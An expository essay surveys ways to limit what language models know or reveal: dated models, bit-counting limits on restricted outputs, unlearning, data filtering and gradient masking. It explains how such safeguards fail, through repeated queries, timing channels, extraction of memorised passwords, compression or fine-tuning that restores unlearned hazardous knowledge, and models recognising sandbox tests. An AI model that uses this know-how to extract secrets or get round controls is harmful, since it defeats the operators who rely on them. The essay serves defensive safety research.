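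*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tests a later version of the yearly models that follows instructions. When asked to complete sentences about major events, the models got 76 of 80 right if the event came before their cutoff and none of 76 if it came after. Where the missing word was "COVID", most of the models from before 2020 wrote "Asian flu". The models had no later knowledge to suppress, so the result did not depend on the wording of the prompt.

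### How large is the bias?

With dated models, researchers can run a backtest twice, once with models that could not know the future and once with a model that could. Yan and colleagues did this with 61,290 sets of company news headlines from 2014 to 2024, which the models rated as good, bad or neutral for the share price. In the run without future knowledge, the model from the end of the previous year rated each year's headlines. In the other, the 2024 model rated all of them.

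A one-standard-deviation difference in the honest ratings went with a difference of 28.3 basis points (0.283 percentage points) in the next day's return. With the 2024 model, the difference in return was 33.0 basis points.

Yan and colleagues' main measure of the bias, which they call the lookahead premium, is much larger at 26.4 basis points. It comes from a different calculation. Write f for the honest rating and b for the 2024 model's rating. They fitted the next day's return, r, after adjusting for the company and the date, as

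r = β₁f + β₂(b − f).

The premium is the effect of a typical disagreement, b − f. The right-hand side equals (β₁ − β₂)f + β₂b, so β₂ is positive whenever the second rating adds useful information to the first. A second rating of an ambiguous headline usually does, even from a model with no information about the future. The 26.4 figure therefore probably combines lookahead with the benefit of a second rating. Using an older model for the second rating would show how much each contributes. The simple difference of 4.7 points is a better guide to how much the backtest exaggerates, although the 2024 model may also be slightly better at reading headlines.

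He and colleagues had found little bias in a similar task. They used several models to predict next-day returns from news between 2008 and 2023, and compared the portfolios by Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by how much returns fluctuate. ChronoBERT, using the previous year's version of the model for each year's predictions, reached 4.80. Llama 3.1, which is over 50 times larger and had seen text from the whole period, reached 4.90, and the difference was not statistically significant. Any advantage from size or from knowing the future would have helped Llama, so He and colleagues reasonably call the bias modest, though they add that it depends on the model and the application.

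This fits what Li and colleagues found across subjects. Under the instruction, the gap was 0.111 for geopolitics and only 0.010 for business. The winner of an election appears on thousands of pages, but very few mention how one company's shares moved on a given day.

### The price in size and ability

Dated models are small and much weaker than commercial ones. The base model for the instruction-following ChronoGPT had been trained on 70 billion tokens, compared with 2.2 trillion for Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, an ordinary model of similar size. An automatic judge preferred ChronoGPT's answers to Qwen's only 12.6% of the time for the 1999 version and 16.8% for the 2024 version.

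Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, argue that dated models perform worse mostly because of their limited scale, not the date limit itself. They trained dated models with up to 4 billion weights on as many as a trillion tokens. The largest averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and language understanding, compared with 48.9% for ChronoGPT. Google's Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size, still did better at 69.2%, and a version of Gemma with a quarter as many weights scored 58.5%.

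More computing power could narrow the gap for recent cutoffs, but it can't create more text from before 2000, and every new cutoff needs at least some new training. A dated model also can't show how well a particular commercial model forecasts, because the two are different models.

A dated model can still serve as a baseline. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above 2%. Some dated models that could not have known most of the answers scored as high as 0.64, where chance is 0.5, apparently by guessing from the era. A modern model that scored 0.6 would therefore have seemed to remember something if it were compared only with chance. Six of the seven modern models beat a version of ChronoGPT that could not have known the outcomes, which is much better evidence of memory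 than beating chance.

Arunkumar and colleagues then had the same models read statements from the US central bank as part of a system for estimating current growth. Knowing the future changed the size of the system's errors by a few percent at most, but they only had enough data to reliably detect changes of about 9% or more.

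## What restricted outputs can and cannot stop

Telling a model to ignore what it has learned works only in part, and training a new model without the knowledge is expensive. But knowledge in the weights can affect the world only through the model's output, which the runtime can restrict. If a model has memorised a whole textbook but the runtime passes on only "yes" or "no", each reply reveals very little of the textbook.

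Quantitative information flow is the branch of security theory that measures how much secret information a program leaks. Noninterference forbids any leak, and many useful programs can't meet that standard. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) gives the example of a password checker, which reveals that a guess is wrong whenever it rejects one. To allow leaks of that size and forbid larger ones, we need a way to measure them.

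### Counting the possible outputs

Smith imagines an observer who sees a program's output and then gets one guess at its secret. Let V be the chance of guessing correctly before seeing the output, and V′ the average chance afterwards. The leak, in bits, is

log₂(V′ / V).

A program leaks 1 bit if its output doubles the observer's chance of guessing the secret, and 3 bits if the output multiplies that chance by eight.

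Suppose the secret is a 32-bit number, all values are equally likely, and the program prints the last five bits. Each of the 32 possible outputs fits about 134 million secrets. The observer's chance of guessing the secret is still tiny, but it is 32 times what it was, so the leak is log₂ 32 = 5 bits. Smith proves more generally that a program with N possible outputs leaks log₂ N bits if it always gives the same output for the same secret and all secrets are equally likely.

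Language models are partly random, and some secrets are likelier than others. In that case log₂ N is an upper limit, which follows from Smith's formula for the observer's chance:

V′ = Σ over outputs of the largest value, over all secrets, of P(secret) × P(output | secret).

Each term is at most V, because P(secret) is at most V and the other factor is at most 1. N outputs give N terms, so V′ ≤ N × V and the leak is at most log₂ N. Over k calls there are Nᵏ possible output sequences, so the limit becomes k × log₂ N.

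Most earlier work used Shannon's measure, which averages over all possible secrets. Smith shows that this can be badly misleading. For example, a secret might have 64 binary digits. One program prints the whole secret if it is divisible by eight and otherwise prints "1". Another always prints the last nine digits. On Shannon's measure, the first leaks about 8 bits and the second leaks 9, so the second looks slightly worse. But the first reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while an observer of the second has less than one chance in a quadrillion of guessing it. On Smith's measure, the first leaks about 61 bits.

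In Smith's setting the secret is an input, while here it is whatever the weights contain. The proof applies to both because it depends only on the number of outputs, not on where the secret is stored. An operator can therefore apply the limit even though nobody can list what a model has learned.

The count of possible outputs has to include everything the observer can tell apart. A model that picks one of eight options but may also refuse has nine possible outputs, which can carry up to 3.17 bits per reply. If some replies take noticeably longer than others, the delay carries information too. The runtime can prevent this by releasing every reply after the same interval.

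### Yes or no, a fixed list, or free text

FIDES already restricts outputs in this way for a different purpose. It can require a yes-or-no answer from its quarantined model. Costa and colleagues rank this and other output types by how much information they can carry, with yes/no at the bottom, a fixed list of options above it, and free text at the top. The runtime enforces the type through constrained decoding, which rules out every token that would break the required format at each step and leaves the model to choose among the rest. An attacker's email can change which option the model picks but can't add one to the list.

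The type then becomes part of the data's label, for example "untrusted, public, yes/no". A policy that accepts this label but rejects free text limits the email's influence to 1 bit.

These labels don't track how much information the answers carry in total. When FIDES combines two pieces of data, it joins their types as well as their security labels, and joining "yes/no" with "yes/no" gives "yes/no". A context with twenty such answers therefore gets the same type as a context with one, although twenty answers can carry 20 bits. An operator who wants to limit the total needs a separate counter.

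Costa and colleagues use types to limit what untrusted data can do to an agent, and FIDES still lets the planning model write to the user in free text. To limit what leaves the weights, the operator would have to restrict that final reply too. The restriction makes an enormous difference to how much one reply can carry:

| Output | Possible outputs | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
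| One of eight options | 8 | 3 bits |
| A four-digit number | 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
| 500 tokens of free text, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000⁵⁰⁰ | About 8,300 bits |

The last figure is 500 × log₂ 100,000, or 500 × 16.6. Ordinary prose carries far less, because most sequences of tokens are gibberish.

### A glaze recipe and a chess game

Suppose a pottery has trained an assistant on its own documents, including a secret glaze recipe. The recipe is about 1,000 characters long, or 8,000 bits at eight bits per character. An assistant that writes free text could print it in one reply. If the assistant can only choose among eight options, each answer reveals at most three bits, so a competitor needs at least 8,000 ÷ 3, or about 2,700, answers to get the full text. A program could ask that many questions in an afternoon, so the operator also has to limit the number of questions. At twenty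 a day, extracting the recipe would take more than four months.

This estimate assumes that the competitor starts with nothing. A competitor who has nearly worked out the glaze, and only needs to know which of eight firing temperatures to use, can learn that from a single answer. The bound limits only the amount of information that passes, even though the last missing detail can be worth more to the competitor than all the earlier ones.

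Who writes the questions also matters. Smith compares two ways of finding a secret number with yes-or-no questions. Questions like "Is it above 1,200?" can halve the possibilities each time, so twenty of them can distinguish about a million numbers. Questions like "Is it exactly 1,237?" rule out one number at a time, so twenty of them can distinguish only 21 cases. Both kinds leak 1 bit per question by Smith's measure. He raises this as a concern about the measure, because the leak from one question doesn't predict how much a series will reveal. If the operator fixes the question, for instance "Which of these eight departments should handle this letter?", a competitor will probably learn much less about the pottery's glazes than the bound allows.

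Strategic knowledge can have its effect without leaving the model. In chess, for example, a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so each move a program makes carries about 5 bits, and 40 moves carry about 200. The program may have an opening book, a stored list of good replies to common openings. If the book held one 5-bit reply for each of 100,000 positions, it would contain 500,000 bits, and an opponent would have to play at least 2,500 games to copy it from the moves alone. A channel of 5 bits a move is still enough for the program to play at full strength and win the first game, because it applies its knowledge itself and only has to send its choices.

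A strong adviser can turn an even match into a clear advantage with less than 5 bits a move. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), a strong chess engine watched games between other engines and advised one side on a few moves. With at most two advised moves a game, that side's average score was about 0.71, where a win counts as 1 and an even match would give 0.5. Specifying two moves takes about 10 bits. Choosing which two of 40 turns to advise on adds almost 10 more, since there are 780 possible pairs. The total is about 20 bits a game, which is less than two tokens of free text.

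The two kinds of knowledge differ here because of who uses them. To make the glaze, the competitor has to receive the recipe. But a model that controlled a kiln directly could follow the recipe by choosing one of eight temperatures every few minutes, without writing the recipe down. Restricted outputs therefore limit the use of technical knowledge only when a person has to receive it. Once a model can run the equipment, the operator has to rely on limits on the model's authority, such as which kiln it controls and what materials are inside.

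### Drexler's case for bounded tasks

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a system can know a great deal about the world and still be safe if its task and resources are narrow. His main example is machine translation. Google had trained its translators on tens of millions of sentence pairs. To translate text on any subject well, a system would need to know about chemistry, sport and human motives, but its task is only to turn one text into another. Drexler expected many other tasks to fit this pattern, from driving cars to designing a city's transport system.

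The capacity bound can't explain why a translator is safe, because a translator outputs free text. A 500-token translation has the same limit of about 8,300 bits as any other reply of that length. The source text restricts an honest translator further. If each sentence has a thousand acceptable translations, a translator that keeps to them has only about 10 bits of choice per sentence. But the runtime can't check which translations are acceptable without a second system that can also process both languages. Even 10 bits are enough to choose whether a contract clause says "must" or "should".

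Drexler also relies on controls at a system's boundaries. A component can't output information that was in neither its training nor its inputs. This is correct, and it is a stronger safeguard than any limit on output because it holds however many questions somebody asks. But it does little for a language model trained on a large part of the web. According to FHI, the Oxford institute that published it, an earlier report by Drexler explores ways to control which specialised knowledge a problem-solving system receives and retains.

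His prediction that developers would remove surplus abilities to save computing power has failed so far. He wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, but companies now sell the same general models for translation, programming and much else, and usually set the narrow task with an instruction in the context.

For strategic decisions, Drexler proposes that AI systems suggest options and people choose. He argues that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and that someone in a hurry can scan the list and pick one on instinct. Leaders would therefore have little reason to hand over control.

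When a system offers a person a short list of plans, it has already made most of the decision. Suppose there are a million possible plans, so that choosing one takes about 20 bits of information. If the system narrows them to eight and a person picks one, the system has supplied about 17 bits and the person 3. The person can still reject a bad plan if it looks bad, but will never see the other 999,992. Drexler would have several systems with different knowledge propose plans and others criticise them, so that no single system chooses all the options. That helps to the extent that the systems differ, but models trained on much the same web text will have learned many of the same things about people.

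He has a more precise answer to the worry that an adviser will manipulate its client. Let p be the chance that the client accepts a piece of advice and r the benefit if they do. A developer who trains the system on overall results rewards it for

p × r,

which it can increase by making the advice more persuasive. Drexler suggests rewarding it for r alone, the benefit on the assumption that the client accepts. Take one plan with a benefit of 10 that half of clients would accept, and another with a benefit of 8 that 90% would accept. The first rule scores them 5 and 7.2 and favours the easier sale, while the second favours the better plan.

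This removes one reason for a model to learn manipulation during training, but not what the model has already learned about persuasion from human writing. It requires a measure of r that doesn't depend on how appealing the advice is, which is hard to get if the people who score the results have read the advice. Drexler warned that competition might favour the most appealing advisers, as it favours news stories that attract attention by being false.

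### Keeping models of people out

Kumar and Garrabrant, whose imagined AI also designs a city's transit system, reached a much more cautious conclusion. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, they want human review to remain an "independent audit". They compare a system that has learned how people judge designs to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject, so that higher scores are weaker evidence of what the student knows.

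We can put numbers on this with a deliberately simple case. Engineers submit eight transit designs, and a model picks one, so its output is 3 bits. Each design has a real quality and a surface appeal, which vary independently and by the same amount. Reviewers can't separate the two, and their rating is the sum. If both follow the usual bell curve, these are the averages for the chosen design, in standard deviations above a typical one:

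| What the model looks for | Quality | Appeal | Reviewers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quality | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Highest rating | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Highest appeal | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

A model that looks for the highest rating gets a better review than one that looks for quality, but the city gets a worse transit system. A model that looks only for appeal gets the same average rating as one that looks only for quality. Every row has the same number of bits, so the capacity bound can't distinguish them.

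Restricting the output reduces the problem. With a million designs to choose from instead of eight, the 1.4 in the table would be 4.9, and a model that writes its own designs has far more than a million possibilities. But the effect grows slowly with the number of options, so cutting them from a million to eight reduces the information from 20 bits to 3 and still leaves more than a quarter of the effect.

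Kumar and Garrabrant's alternative is to build systems that have no model of people. In the example, such a system would have no information about appeal and could not select for it, so only the first row would remain possible. This approach applies Drexler's principle about missing information to strategic knowledge. Unlike restrictions on the output, it works at any output size.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that the audit still isn't fully independent. If reviewers reject a design, the developers will change the system and try again, and after enough attempts they may end up with a system whose designs merely look good. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its reviewers. Smith's way of counting supports their view. If review stops at the first pass and lasts at most ten rounds, there are only eleven possible histories, so the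 verdicts carry at most 3.5 bits about what reviewers accept. Written comments would carry more. A model trained on human text already has far more information about people than that before the first review.

Their other main reason is the risk of bugs. If a programming mistake reverses a system's objective, they would rather that objective be about abstract puzzles than about what people care about, because a system that understands human preferences could do more harm by working against them. Restricting the output can help a great deal here, mostly because of which options it allows. If engineers have checked all eight transit designs, a faulty model can do no more harm than choosing the worst one. But if one of the eight options is to shut the network down, a single 3-bit answer can do that. An operator will usually gain more by removing dangerous options than by shortening the list.

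The sharpest disagreement is over models of human approval. Drexler wants developers to train these models on material such as news, fiction and court records, and use them to flag plans that people would object to. Kumar and Garrabrant use a highly accurate model of people's yes-or-no approval as an example of what could go wrong, because a system that optimises for approval may satisfy the model without giving people what they want.

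Both could be right, depending on how freely the planner can consult the approval model. With free access, the planner can search through thousands of plans for one that scores well. If the approval model is a separate component that answers only "object" or "don't object", and the planner gets three attempts, there are four possible histories, so at most 2 bits reach the planner. The approval model then works as a veto and gives the planner little to optimise against. But this works only if the planner doesn't already know how people judge plans, and a language model trained on human text already has that knowledge.

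The same knowledge affects sandbox tests, because models can often recognise a test from what they have learned.

A system without any model of people has problems of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that when people write down exactly what they want, they usually leave out something they care about. A system that understands people can fill such gaps, but one that doesn't needs a complete specification, and nobody knows how to write one for a transit system, which exists to serve people. They conclude that developers should decide early whether a system will model people, because it is best to do it either very well or not at all.

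### When the secret is itself a key

If a model has memorised a password, its knowledge can't be separated from its authority, because a password works for anyone who has it. A glaze recipe, by contrast, is useful only to someone with a kiln and the ingredients. An agent that knows a password and can reach the login page can do things there that its operator never meant to allow.

Passwords and keys are also short. The four-digit code to the side door fits into five answers from a list of eight. A typical 128-bit encryption key takes 43 such answers, while the glaze recipe takes some 2,700, and 500 tokens of free text could hold 64 such keys. The capacity bound therefore gives the least protection to secrets like passwords and keys, which can do the most damage per bit.

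Limits on guessing don't help much either when a model has memorised the secret. With 10,000 equally likely door codes, a lock that shuts after five wrong attempts gives a stranger one chance in 2,000. Smith's general rule is that m guesses succeed with probability at most m × V, where V is the probability of the most likely value. V is 1 in 10,000 for a stranger, but at least one half for somebody who can consult a model that has memorised the code and gives it half the time. The bound for five guesses is then above 1, so it no longer limits the chance of success.

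Knowing the name of an unforgeable capability isn't enough to use it. When a Unix program opens a file, the operating system records the open file in a table that belongs to that program and gives the program a number, such as 3. When the program asks to read from file 3, the system looks up the number in that table. A model might have seen "file 3" in millions of training documents, but the number doesn't give it access to a file unless the system has put an entry for it in the model's table.

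Some systems that look similar don't have this property. For example, a link that opens a shared document for anyone who has it is effectively a long password. If somebody pastes the link into a public web page and a crawler collects the page, a model trained on that page may memorise the link like any other text.

The simplest defence is to change the password. The pottery can make its old door code useless by setting a new one, even though it can't remove the old code from its assistant's weights. A model's weights can't contain a credential created after its training text ends, unless later training adds it. Many systems also issue access tokens that expire within hours, long before anyone could train a model on them.

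Designers can also keep new credentials away from the model. The model requests a service by name, and the runtime adds the password just before the request goes out, much as FIDES substitutes the contents of a variable. Because the password never enters the context, it can't appear in the model's replies or in conversation logs that a developer might later use for training.

Logging in to an important account can require a hardware security key, a physical device storing a secret that never leaves it. The service sends the key a new random number, and the key computes a reply that is valid only for that number, so a model that had memorised every previous reply still couldn't log in.

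Where none of this is possible, as with an old machine whose manufacturer gave it a permanent password, the operator can block the agent from connecting to the machine. This protects the machine from the agent, but not from a user who extracts the password from the model and connects another way.

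## Keeping knowledge out of the weights, or removing it later

The pottery could have protected its glaze recipe more simply by leaving it out of the assistant's training documents. This approach is called data filtering. The developer decides what the model should not learn, runs a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) over all the training data, deletes whatever the classifier flags, and trains on the rest.

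Unlearning alters the weights of a model that has already learned the material, because retraining a large model from scratch is expensive. The developer chooses one set of text for the model to forget and another for it to retain. A simple method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training objective on the first set, so each adjustment makes the actual next token less likely. A more elaborate method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), pushes the model's internal activations towards a random pattern on the first set while aiming to keep them unchanged on the second. If either method works, the model fails to produce the material when someone asks for it.

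### Telling a hidden answer from a missing one

A model can fail because it lacks the knowledge or because it has only stopped giving the answer. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference using the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. Suppose the year had been 1949, and a developer had trained a model on that world's text and then made it unlearn the fact. If unlearning removes the fact completely, the final weights should be the same in both worlds, apart from the usual randomness of training. Write Y for the correct answer and θ′ for the weights after unlearning. The condition is

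I(θ′; Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information. Somebody who could read the weights perfectly would then learn nothing about the answer. This amounts to noninterference for the weights themselves. A model that has only learned to say "I don't know" gives the same reply in both worlds, but its weights still differ.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an elicitation test. They choose facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, and apply unlearning to all of them. Then they retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. Retraining can't have taught the model the facts it is tested on, so if it answers correctly, those facts were still in its weights and retraining only made them accessible again.

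Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, using 628 facts for retraining and 157 for the test. They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and a form of gradient ascent. After retraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on facts learned in pretraining. This ratio slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing on a four-choice test scores 25%, but most of the knowledge still survived. If the original model scored 70%, for example, an 88% recovery would mean a score of about 62%, which keeps 81% of the original's lead over guessing.

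The same methods seemed to work better on invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model in a short extra round of training. Tests that plant facts this way may therefore make unlearning seem more reliable than it is. A low score on the elicitation test is weaker evidence than a high one, because a better attack might still recover the answers.

### Newer ways to undo unlearning

Unlearning can also fail without an attacker. Before releasing a model, companies often compress it by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels, so that each weight takes 4 bits. This can bring back what the model had unlearned, and Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu explain why in *Forgetting That Sticks* (May 2026). In the version of Llama they studied, the closest levels are about 0.00084 apart. Unlearning by gradient ascent spreads its changes over all 8 billion weights, and they estimate that it can't move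 a typical weight by more than about 0.000002 without damaging the model's other knowledge. Nearly every weight therefore rounds to the same level as it would have without the unlearning.

In tests by Sadhu and colleagues on hazardous biology, compressing models that had unlearned the material through gradient ascent raised their accuracy by up to 5 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, and by 6 to 7 according to its introduction. These gains are modest, though the paper cites an earlier study in which up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge came back. Some methods withstood compression only because they had removed so little knowledge, lowering accuracy by an average of 1.6 points.

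Their own method, MANSU, changes only the layers that contribute most to the unwanted answers and enlarges any change that rounding would erase. Compression then lowered accuracy on the target questions by another 4 points. This solves the rounding problem for one compression format, but it doesn't show that further training wouldn't bring the knowledge back.

In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether unlearning could stop a model from learning something later. They started with a small Qwen model that had never seen the test facts, which were about 20 authors. They applied four unlearning methods using some facts about each author, then trained the resulting models on other facts about the same authors. All four models learned a good deal. On a measure of how much of the new text a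 model can reproduce, the model treated with RMU, one of the four methods, rose from 0.032 to 0.257.

The paper's explanation is that these methods make certain outputs unlikely now but don't limit how strongly new text can change the weights. It proposes pushing selected internal units into a range where training hardly affects them. In a preliminary experiment, blocking updates through the most sensitive 10% of units reduced what the model learned by only 24%, so most of the learning didn't depend on those units.

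### Deep Ignorance

Filtering should do better on the elicitation test because there is no hidden knowledge to uncover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest filtering experiment described here. It focuses on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A sandbox offers no protection there because whoever downloads the model also controls the runtime.

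O'Brien and colleagues' filter has two stages. A language model first listed technical terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. A program then searched every training document for those terms and kept the documents with fewer than two, which made up more than 90% of the total. In the second stage, a classifier checked the rest and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and deleted every document the word search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

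O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering, on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models with published questions that are harmless but stand in for dangerous knowledge. Many of these questions can be answered without that knowledge. Always choosing the longest option, for example, scores 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side. On this test, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no loss on unrelated subjects.

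O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the sensitive documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. This was a harsher test than Deeb and Roger's, because the documents could teach the model the subject from scratch.

A gentler attack gives the clearest evidence that the knowledge was missing from the filtered models, not hidden in them. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which contain very little about the subject. This training quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a trained model's internal values when the model processes forbidden text. The articles could not have supplied the answers these models then gave, so the answers must have come from the weights. The same training did not change the filtered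 models' scores.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run it can probably run it for longer. They think attackers will find good training text harder to get than computing power, since the set of documents and questions they used cost its makers over $200,000. But they say the relation between the effort of collecting such text and the damage it can do is poorly understood.

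They also tried replacing the missing biology with false biology. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores, perhaps because the models learned enough of the vocabulary to guess well.

### Filtering single words

Deleting a whole document wastes a lot of text if only one paragraph is about the unwanted subject. A filter that classifies whole documents can also miss a short passage in an unrelated one, and short passages can be enough for a model to learn from. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages.

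*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, February 2026) therefore filters individual tokens. Its classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, so it can distinguish a medical virus from a computer virus. Training then ignores the flagged tokens when adjusting the weights. A stricter version also replaces each flagged token with a blank marker, so the model never sees it. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve.

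With the stricter version, the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the computing power. The model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one model wrongly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Scores in biology fell slightly, and scores in other subjects were unaffected.

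The factor of 7,000 exaggerates the difficulty for an attacker. A model's predictions improve slowly as computing power increases, so a moderate difference in quality corresponds to a very large difference in computing power. When Rathi and Radford trained the models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered one, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text as a model treated with RMU, which is a large advantage for filtering but far smaller than 7,000.

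After the same refusal training, the more strictly filtered model declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. A developer might worry that a model with no medical knowledge couldn't recognise the questions it should decline, but Rathi and Radford suggest that it only has to notice that the words are unfamiliar.

### Confining a subject to a few weights

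Every filter misses some documents, and the model learns from whatever gets through. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, December 2025) describes selective gradient masking, a method that keeps the unwanted text in training but controls which weights it can change.

To remove biology, they reserve a small part of each layer before training begins. Articles labelled as biology may change only the reserved weights. For a sample of articles labelled as other subjects, the training program switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. All remaining text trains the whole model as usual. When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. (A developer who keeps a copy from before this last step has a model with a removable part.)

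This helps with labelling mistakes because the reserved weights are already good at biology, so an unlabelled biology article mostly strengthens those weights, and the last step erases what the model learned from it. Shilov and colleagues measured the effect with children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After the last step, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model whose training included 965,000 tokens of it. That is less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish, whereas a filter with the same gaps would have let the model learn from all of it.

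They also trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia and removed biology. Then they trained it on biology articles again, mixed with others, and counted the steps until it predicted biology as well as a model that had never lost it:

| Method | Steps to undo it | Biology text used, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
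| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Masking lasted seven times as long as RMU but no longer than the stricter filter. It removed more biology knowledge than either filter and kept more medicine and chemistry than the stricter one. It needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

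Before filtering, the training text contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion), and undoing the stricter filter took about two thirds of that amount. That is close to learning the subject from scratch, as one would expect if the knowledge was absent. But these are very small models, and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well they predicted text, not whether they could use the biology.

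### Training against the subject

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) trains the model against some of the documents that a filter would normally just discard. It removes the most medical documents from the training text, up to 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step of gradient ascent on text from the most medical quarter of what was removed, to make the model less likely to predict that text.

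They then trained the finished models on medical papers and counted how many million tokens each needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model:

| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
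| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER needed about 20 times as much text as document filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. RMU added little, even on top of filtering.

These are small amounts of text, though. A 75,000-word novel is about 0.1 million tokens, so an attacker could undo document filtering with one book's worth of medical papers and DETER with about twenty. Glarou and Jaggi point out that every method failed within the attacks they ran. On medical questions, DETER stayed ahead of document filtering throughout a longer attack, but token filtering had caught up with DETER by the end, at about 16 million tokens.

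These figures look inconsistent with the earlier experiments, in which filtering withstood 85 million tokens or more of further training. Different targets for the attacker probably explain much of the difference. Shilov and colleagues' attacker had to match a model trained on the same encyclopedia's biology articles. Glarou and Jaggi's attacker had to predict medical papers as well as a model trained on educational web pages, and a little training on such papers teaches a model their style as well as their facts. Answering questions correctly, the standard in *Deep Ignorance*, is harder still. A figure for resistance to further training therefore means little unless the reader knows which test was used, and comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than comparisons between experiments.

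### Bad labels and overlapping subjects

The subject a developer wants to remove rarely has a clear boundary. According to Shilov and colleagues, the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the documents about its target subject, but only 44% of the documents it flags are about that subject. A developer can filter more broadly to miss fewer dangerous documents, but this also deletes more harmless ones.

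Rathi and Radford tested how much errors matter by randomly flipping some of their classifier's decisions. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A poor classifier could still work if they set it to delete anything even slightly suspicious, but then the model lost more general knowledge and had to be larger to compensate. In DETER, a false alarm can do extra harm because the developer may train the model against a useful document as well as withholding it.

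Published accounts of commercial models contain little about any of this. O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers mentioned filtering for harmful content in 2025, but none explained precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

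The same fact often has good and bad uses, so better classifiers can't solve the problem of overlap. The molar-mass arithmetic in the baking soda example also works for an explosive, and a model without it couldn't do school chemistry. The experiments show milder versions of this loss. When Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge, their model got slightly worse at biology. All the methods that Glarou and Jaggi compared made their largest model worse at biology questions, and token filtering and RMU did about twice as much damage as document filtering.

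Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users. The developer wouldn't need to train the complete model from scratch, because adding the missing subject back takes fairly little compute for anyone who already has the text. This also makes it easier for an attacker with the text and the weights to restore the subject.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using documents in its context. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models did well on the sensitive questions when O'Brien and colleagues included a passage with the answer in the prompt.

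### Working out what nobody wrote down

Even a perfect filter removes only explicit statements of a fact, and a model may be able to infer the fact from the documents that remain. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by training GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements, each giving the distance or direction between a known city, such as Sydney, and a city labelled City 50337. No statement gave the city's real name or mentioned a place less than 2,000 kilometres from it. In principle, three distances are enough to fix a point on the globe, but each statement gave only one measurement, with some error added.

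City 50337 was Paris, and across five such cities the trained models gave the correct name 56% of the time. They could also answer questions about the country and its food without writing out any reasoning first. An ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed when Treutlein and colleagues instead put up to 200 of the statements into its context. The trained models had therefore probably made the connection during training, where nobody could have read it.

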